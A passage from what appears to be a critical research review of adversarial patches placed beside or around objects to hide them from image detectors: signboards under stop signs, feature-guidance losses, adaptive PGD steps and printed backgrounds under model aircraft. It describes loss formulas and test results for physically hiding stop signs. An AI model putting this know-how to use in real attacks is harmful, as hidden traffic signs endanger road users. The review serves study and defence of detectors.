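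Lian and colleagues did not test noise beside the aircraft, because a patch there covers nothing. The random strips in the two car studies suggest that such a control was needed anyway, and so do Lian and colleagues' own transfer results. When they tested patches beside the aircraft on Swin Transformer, AP was between 57.72 and 68.88 whichever detector the patch was optimised on, and the patch made for Swin was only the third most effective. On YOLOv3, two patches made for other detectors did slightly better than its own. If the optimised pattern caused all the damage, the patch made for a detector should usually lower its AP clearly more than the others do. This happened on YOLOv2, where the matching patch left AP at 20.72 and the others left it between 44.84 and 58.02. Some of the damage on the other detectors may therefore come from having any conspicuous square next to an aircraft.

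The small size of the objects probably also helps these patches work. At COWC's 15 centimetres per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long spans 30 pixels, and a strip beside it is only a few pixels away, well inside the region that supplies most of a detector's evidence. Li and colleagues had already found that small objects are the easiest to disturb from the background. By contrast, a sign on the pavement may be several body widths from a pedestrian who fills a large part of a car camera's picture. The aerial results apply to adjacent patches around small objects and provide little evidence about distant ones.

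### Distance from patch to object

None of these studies moved an otherwise unchanged patch away from its target step by step, as Huang and colleagues had done around a stop sign in 2020. *SwitchPatch* (2025) studies physical patches whose effect an attacker can switch with a trigger. As a separate trigger moved farther from a stop sign, up to 20 centimetres away, the success rate on YOLOv5 fell from 95.5 to 51.5 per cent. Beyond 30 centimetres, the trigger's influence was negligible. These results are for a trigger working together with a patch, not for a patch acting alone, and the centimetres cannot be converted to pixels without knowing the camera's distance and lens.

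The paper offers two explanations for the decline: the optimisation included too little variation in position, and the network's receptive fields are limited. The published curve is consistent with both. If the optimisation was at fault, a trigger optimised over a wider range of positions should work farther out, as random placement did for Pavlitskaya and colleagues. If the trigger's influence on the detector fades with distance because of the limited receptive fields, more variation would spread the same weak effect over more places.

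Distance is a separate factor because moving the camera back shrinks the patch, the object and the gap between them together. In *SwitchPatch*, success also fell as the camera moved back. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested printed squares of three sizes below traffic lights. The 45-centimetre square, one and a half times the width of the light, failed to suppress red lights as the distance grew, while the 60- and 75-centimetre squares performed alike at every distance tried. The evaluation was visual and gives no success rates, but it suggests that a printed patch needs a minimum size for a given range and that making it larger helps little, much like the digital patches that stopped improving at around 100 pixels.

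## Patches beside a chosen object, 2019 to 2026

Pavlitskaya and colleagues found that a patch is much less effective when it has to work at every position in an image. An attacker can avoid this by fixing the patch next to one object, for example by attaching a board to the post of a stop sign. The board doesn't cover any of the sign, and its position relative to the sign stays the same in every view. As a car approaches, the sign, the board and the gap between them grow at the same rate in the camera's image.

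In the notation of the earlier formulas, the patch's location is no longer random. It follows from the object's bounding box $B$ by a fixed rule $C$, so the attacker solves

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(A(p,x,C(B),t)),\,y)\big]$$

and averages only over images and the remaining transformations, such as changes of light. Huang and colleagues note that a convolutional network without fully connected layers responds in roughly the same way to a pattern wherever it lies in the image. When the sign and the board move together, the response to the pair should therefore change little. It will still change somewhat, because shifting both by one pixel alters how they line up with the network's coarser grids.

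The distance between the board and the sign is fixed in sign heights, so it grows in pixels as the car approaches. A distance of 1.5 sign heights is 30 pixels if the sign is 20 pixels high and 300 pixels if it is 200 pixels high. Since influence in a convolutional network fades over a certain number of pixels, the board could lose some of its effect as the car gets closer. Any such loss would be reduced because the board also grows in the image, and because detectors such as YOLOv3 score large objects on a coarse grid whose outputs draw on a wider area.

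### A signboard below each stop sign

In 2019, Yi Huang, Adams Wai-Kin Kong and Kwok-Yan Lam published two papers on patches placed beside the target object, *Adversarial signboard against object detector* and *Attacking object detectors without changing the target object*. According to Saha and colleagues, the signboard fools the detector when it is below each stop sign in the image. They contrast it with their own corner patch, which can be far from every object and hide all objects of a class at once.

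The signboard's weakness was its short range. In 2020, Huang and colleagues wrote that the 2019 patches had to be very close to the target. They concluded that detectors are relatively hard to attack physically when the attacker has no access to the target or its immediate surroundings. In their tests on ordinary Faster R-CNN, the patch rarely hid the sign even at the distance for which they had optimised it, which supports this conclusion.

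Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, also placed the patch beside the object and claimed to be the first to attack detectors this way. (Their "trigger" is an ordinary adversarial patch, since nobody has tampered with the detector.) They base the claim on two features: the patch is outside the object, and its position depends on the object's position. The 2019 signboard already had both, as did the printed strips that Du and colleagues laid around cars in 2021. Lin and colleagues name DPatch and the Lee–Kolter attack as the closest earlier work and cite neither of the 2019 signboard papers. Their claim is therefore wrong as stated, but their way of optimising the patch was new for this task.

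### Steering the detector's features

According to Lin and colleagues, the main difficulty is that a patch outside the object does not destroy the object's features, so the network still registers the object. In the toy example of the pedestrian, her own pixels still contribute 7 to the sum. Most attacks from outside the object try to outweigh that number at the end of the calculation, whereas Lin and colleagues try to change it earlier.

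They divide a detector into three parts. The backbone extracts features from the image, the neck combines them into several feature maps with different receptive fields, and the head turns these maps into boxes, classes and confidences. If the neck's output were the same as for a scene without a stop sign, the head would not detect the sign. They call their method feature guidance because it pushes the neck's output towards what it would be for such a scene.

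A photograph of the identical scene without the sign is rarely available, so they make a substitute by covering the sign's bounding box with a grey rectangle. If $x$ is the original image, $x_{\text{mask}}$ the version with the grey rectangle, $T(x,p)$ the image with patch $p$ beside the sign, and $f_z$ the neck's output, the loss is

$$L_{FG}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert f_z(T(x,p)) - f_z(x_{\text{mask}})\big\rVert_2 .$$

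Suppose the neck outputs only two numbers, which are 9 and 2 for the original image and 1 and 2 for the one with the grey rectangle. An early version of the patch changes the original values to 8 and 4, which are still $\sqrt{7^2+2^2}$, or about 7.3, away from the grey-rectangle values. A better version changes them to 3 and 2, and the distance falls to 2. The grey rectangle appears only in the comparison image, and the stop sign remains fully visible in the image under attack.

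Lin and colleagues add this loss to a more familiar one based on confidence. For each candidate box $i$ with the label "stop sign", they multiply the confidence in the box, $o_i$, by the confidence in the class, $q_i$, and take the highest product in the image:

$$L_{\text{det}}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{i}\; o_i\big(T(x,p)\big)\,q_i\big(T(x,p)\big)\Big].$$

The complete problem, with a term $L_{tv}$ for smoothness, is

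$$\min_{p \in [0,1]}\; L_{\text{det}}(p) + \lambda_{FG}\,L_{FG}(p) + \lambda_{tv}\,L_{tv}(p).$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

The confidence loss depends on a single box per image, while feature guidance gives the optimisation a target for every value in the feature maps. Feature guidance may also help with images in which the detector is very confident, because the function $\sigma$, which turns raw scores into confidences, is almost flat at high scores. Its slope at a raw score of 6 is about a hundredth of its slope at zero, so these images contribute little to a gradient averaged over many images. Lovisotto and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem in attention layers by computing their loss before the softmax.

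Feature guidance also has a likely drawback. The comparison image does not contain the patch, so the loss is lower when the patch leaves the features at its own position unchanged. But the patch can affect the stop sign only by producing unusual features at that position, which then pass through later layers. These aims conflict, so the result probably depends a good deal on the weight $\lambda_{FG}$.

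### Smaller steps near the end

As in PGD, each step changes every pixel by the same amount. A step of 16/255 is about 6 per cent of the full brightness range, so a patch close to its best state repeatedly overshoots it. Lin and colleagues therefore devised a rule called Universal Auto-PGD for halving the step.

The rule groups the passes through the training images into blocks and records the lowest loss and the variance of the loss in each block. If the latest block does not clearly improve on the lowest loss of the preceding blocks, and the loss still varies about as much as before, the program halves the step size and returns to the best patch so far. Small tolerances in both comparisons allow for noise from random changes of light and angle. The rule is modelled on Auto-PGD, which attacks one image at a time, but it monitors the average loss over a whole set of images. The researchers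 found that it also produced smoother patches, which are easier to print.

### Stop signs in COCO photographs

Lin and colleagues optimised universal patches on 600 COCO photographs with stop signs and tested them on another 500. Their success rate is the share of images in which the detector found no stop sign. For methods with several settings, the table gives the best result on the test images.

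| Test images in which the detector missed the stop sign | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee–Kolter attack | 24.0% | 6.67% |
| Lee–Kolter attack with the confidence loss | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| PGD with the confidence loss | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| The same with feature guidance | 62.6% | 56.4% |
| The same with the adaptive step instead | 64.8% | 52.6% |
| Feature guidance and adaptive step | 66.6% | 58.6% |

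(A rate of 6.67 per cent is impossible with 500 images, so that entry must contain a small error.)

Most of the improvement over the Lee–Kolter attack comes from the PGD baseline, not the two new techniques. The baseline accounts for 38.2 of the 42.6 points gained on YOLOv3 and about 44 of the 52 gained on YOLOv5. The full method adds another 4.4 points (22 photographs) on YOLOv3 and 7.6 points (38 photographs) on YOLOv5. These additional gains are slightly overstated because they compare the best of six settings for the full method with the best of two for the baseline.

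Replacing the Lee–Kolter loss with the confidence loss raised success on YOLOv5 almost fivefold. This fits the earlier finding that much of the damage from the Lee–Kolter attack consists of false detections, which do not count as success here.

The jump from the second row of the table to the third, 26.4 points on YOLOv3, is harder to interpret. Both attacks use repeated gradient steps to lower the same confidence, so the difference must come from other parts of the method, such as the placement, the step size or the smoothing. The comparison does not separate these causes, so it does not show how much it helps to keep a patch in a fixed position beside its target.

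Feature guidance on its own had mixed results. Lin and colleagues added it to ordinary PGD in twelve comparisons, using three weights and two step sizes on each detector. The success rate rose in six, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On YOLOv3, with a small weight and a step of 8/255, it fell from 62.2 to 55.2 per cent. They attribute such failures to the extra term making a universal attack harder to optimise.

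With the adaptive step, feature guidance was more dependable and helped in ten of twelve comparisons. The average gain was about 5 points on YOLOv5 but only half a point on YOLOv3. The adaptive step by itself mostly corrected a step size that was too large. It added 8 to 9 points with an initial step size of 16/255, but slightly lowered success on YOLOv5 with an initial step size of 8/255.

Lin and colleagues also attacked training images one at a time, for 500 steps each. In the examples they show, feature guidance lowered the detector's confidence in the stop sign in fewer steps and helped with some images that were hard to attack. This suggests that the technique does affect the object's features, and that the difficulty is finding one pattern that does so in hundreds of photographs.

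The patches generalised to new photographs. The best one for YOLOv3 succeeded almost as often on the test images (66.6 per cent) as on the training images used to optimise it (69.3 per cent).

The success rates probably overstate the effect of the patches. The comparison does not give a miss rate for the same photographs without a patch, and COCO contains small and partly hidden stop signs that a detector may miss anyway. Assuming that a patch does not make a sign easier to detect, the success rates of the weakest patches give a rough upper limit on such misses of about 7 per cent for YOLOv5 and 24 per cent for YOLOv3. The success rates also include stop signs that the detector labels as something else. The comparison does not include a plain board of the same size.

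Despite these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that adjacent patches can hide objects. Lin and colleagues report missed objects rather than a fall in mAP, the patches use valid pixel values, one pattern works on hundreds of unseen images, and the miss rate on YOLOv5 is far higher than ordinary misses could plausibly explain. But all the results in the body of the paper concern stop signs, and in every case Lin and colleagues had the detector's weights.

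The title describes a patch outside the bounding box, but the stated rule only forbids overlap with the object's surface. An octagonal sign fills about 83 per cent of its bounding box, so a patch could lie partly in the box's corners without touching the sign. In the simulator and on the road, Lin and colleagues put the patch below the sign.

### In a simulator and on the road

Lin and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, for a test with a moving camera. The patch from the COCO photographs was unsuitable because simulated images look too different, so they optimised new patches on 242 CARLA images of stop signs. A patch that works on many photographs may therefore fail on a new kind of image.

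They placed each patch under a stop sign, drove a simulated car towards it and recorded nine seconds of video. The detector, YOLOv3, found the sign throughout when there was no patch. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of frames if the video supplied 90 frames.

| Optimisation | Share of the video without a detection | Frames out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 0 |
| PGD | 36.67% | 33 |
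| Adaptive step | 45.56% | 41 |
| PGD with feature guidance | 46.67% | 42 |
| Both | 58.89% | 53 |

Here the full method outperforms PGD by a much wider margin than on the COCO photographs, but the results come from a single approach to a single sign. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 90 frames are much weaker evidence than 90 separate photographs.

With the full method, the detector persistently missed the sign in the last five seconds, when the car was closest. A car travelling at a steady 30 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in that time, so one that relied only on the current frame might not stop. But the detector still found the sign in many earlier frames, and a car that keeps a record of signs could use those detections. Lin and colleagues tested only the detector, not a complete driving system.

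For a road test, the researchers printed the patches, fixed them under a stop sign and filmed from a car. They published curves of the detector's confidence instead of success rates. The effect was unstable at long range, where the patch takes up little of the picture, but became steadier as the car approached. The growing number of pixels between sign and patch therefore did not prevent the attack.

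They also filmed the sign from angles of up to 70 degrees on either side. The confidence was very low from directly in front, but the attack stopped working at about 50 degrees. The random changes they list for the optimisation are noise, contrast, brightness and rotation, none of which reproduces how a board narrows when seen from the side. The limit matters little for a car driving towards the sign. If the sign is 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the angle reaches 50 degrees only when the car is 2.5 metres from passing it.

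The patch made with ordinary PGD was less effective on the road. Lin and colleagues say this is because its rough pattern was lost in printing and filming. If they are right, the adaptive step helped in practice mainly by making the patch smoother, a benefit that success rates on digital images do not measure.

### A printed background around an aircraft

A patch can also surround its target. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, printed patterns to lie under model aircraft. From above, the pattern is visible on all sides of the aircraft, right up to its outline.

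Lian and colleagues call their attack the first physical attack on aerial detection that works through an object's surroundings. But Du and colleagues had already laid printed strips around real cars, a design that Lian and colleagues themselves described in 2022 as a patch that encloses the target. The new element was a background fitted to the object's outline.

To optimise it, they divide the picture of an aircraft into foreground and background with two masks, $M_{fg}$ and $M_{bg}$. If $T$ is the aircraft and $P$ the pattern, the combined picture is

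$$P^c = T \odot M_{fg} + P \odot M_{bg},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Only the background pixels change during the optimisation. The loss is the average objectness of all detected aircraft plus a term for smoothness, much as in their comparison of 2022.

The test used 18 model aircraft and four detectors. FreeAnchor learns which anchor boxes to assign to which objects. The last row shows the results when Lian and colleagues tested a background optimised on YOLOv5 against the other three detectors.

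| Average confidence for 18 model aircraft | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Swin | FreeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.904 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.982 | 0.827 |
| Lian and colleagues' method of 2022 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.867 | 0.894 |
| Printed background | 0.000 | 0.264 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Printed background made for YOLOv5 | – | 0.128 | 0.029 | 0.034 |

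The background hid all 18 aircraft from YOLOv5 and FreeAnchor, and all but one from Swin. Faster R-CNN was less affected. Its confidence averaged 0.264, but was zero for eleven aircraft and more than 0.9 for four. Among the experiments described so far, these are the lowest scores for any printed pattern that leaves its target uncovered.

The transfer between detectors is also unusually strong. Lian and colleagues understate it in their text by reporting a drop from 0.893, 0.967 and 0.914, which are the scores with the patches of Thys and colleagues, transferred from YOLOv5 in the same way. Without any attack, the scores were close to 1.

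But the background made for YOLOv5 worked better on Faster R-CNN than the one made for Faster R-CNN itself. As with the patches beside aircraft in 2022, it is unclear how much the optimised pattern contributes. A busy, high-contrast surface might hide small aircraft from many detectors simply as camouflage, and the comparison does not include a random pattern or an ordinary printed camouflage of the same size. Alternatively, the four detectors may share weaknesses because they all learned from the same collection of aerial images, DOTA.

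### Where the background meets the object

Lin and colleagues' diagnosis, that a patch outside the object leaves the object's features intact, applies less to a background that reaches the object's edge. A 3 × 3 filter centred on the edge of a wing also covers background pixels. After $n$ such layers, every feature up to $n$ pixels inside the outline depends partly on the background. If the fuselage is ten pixels wide, all its features depend partly on the background after about five layers. A stop sign 200 pixels across with a board below it keeps most of its features unaffected through many more layers.

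An aircraft fills only part of its bounding box. The areas between the wings and tail are background, so a pattern placed there covers a good part of the box but none of the aircraft. This undermines defences that rely on the box. Grad-defense penalises influence from outside the box, so it does nothing against a pattern between the wings. Xiang and colleagues count any patch with a pixel inside the box as on the object, and ObjectSeeker can certify fewer objects for that placement than for any other.

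Placing a patch around the target also allows it to be larger. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper on the same attack, starts from the observations that patches work better when they are larger and when they are closer to the target. A patch on top of a small aircraft soon hides the aircraft as it gets larger, while a patch around the aircraft can be as large as the aircraft without covering it. The results therefore do not show that a patch of a given size works better around the target than on it, because the background offered far more area.

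Lian and colleagues call the results of earlier patches placed outside the target unsatisfactory and unstable. In their own 2022 digital tests, however, patches beside aircraft often worked better than patches on the aircraft, so the criticism fits physical tests of such patches better than digital ones.

Fitting the background to real aircraft caused a problem during the optimisation. Aircraft differ in shape and appear from different angles, so a background with one fixed outline covered parts of many of them. Lian and colleagues solved this by moving the whole design, with the picture of a model aircraft at its centre, to a place beside each real aircraft in the training photographs. For a target whose box has its centre at $(u,v)$, a width $w$ and a height $h$, the centre and side of the square design are

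$$\left(u,\; v-\frac{h}{r_d}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{r_s\,w\,h}.$$

The constants $r_d$ and $r_s$ control distance and size. For a box 40 pixels square, with $r_d = 1$ and $r_s = 0.5$, the design is about 28 pixels wide and sits 6 pixels above the aircraft.

The detector then finds two kinds of aircraft, the model inside the design and the real one next to it, and the loss averages the objectness of both. The finished pattern should therefore hide an aircraft standing on it and weaken the detection of others nearby. This combines a surrounding background with an adjacent patch. *CBA* also uses 20 detectors to make patterns, up from 4.

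Work on such backgrounds has continued. Woo and Lee cite a paper of 2025, *Physical adversarial background patch against aerial object detection based on Pareto efficiency*. (A solution is Pareto efficient if no change can improve one aim without harming another.)

The physical tests of 2023 used scale models. A real airliner 40 metres long with a similar wingspan would need a printed surface of at least 1,600 square metres, and the pattern would fit the aircraft's outline only while it stood in the intended position. A board under a stop sign is much easier to install and stays in place beside the sign, but it hides only that sign. A pedestrian would need a panel mounted on something she pushes or pulls, which would require her cooperation, as the cardboard square of 2019 did.
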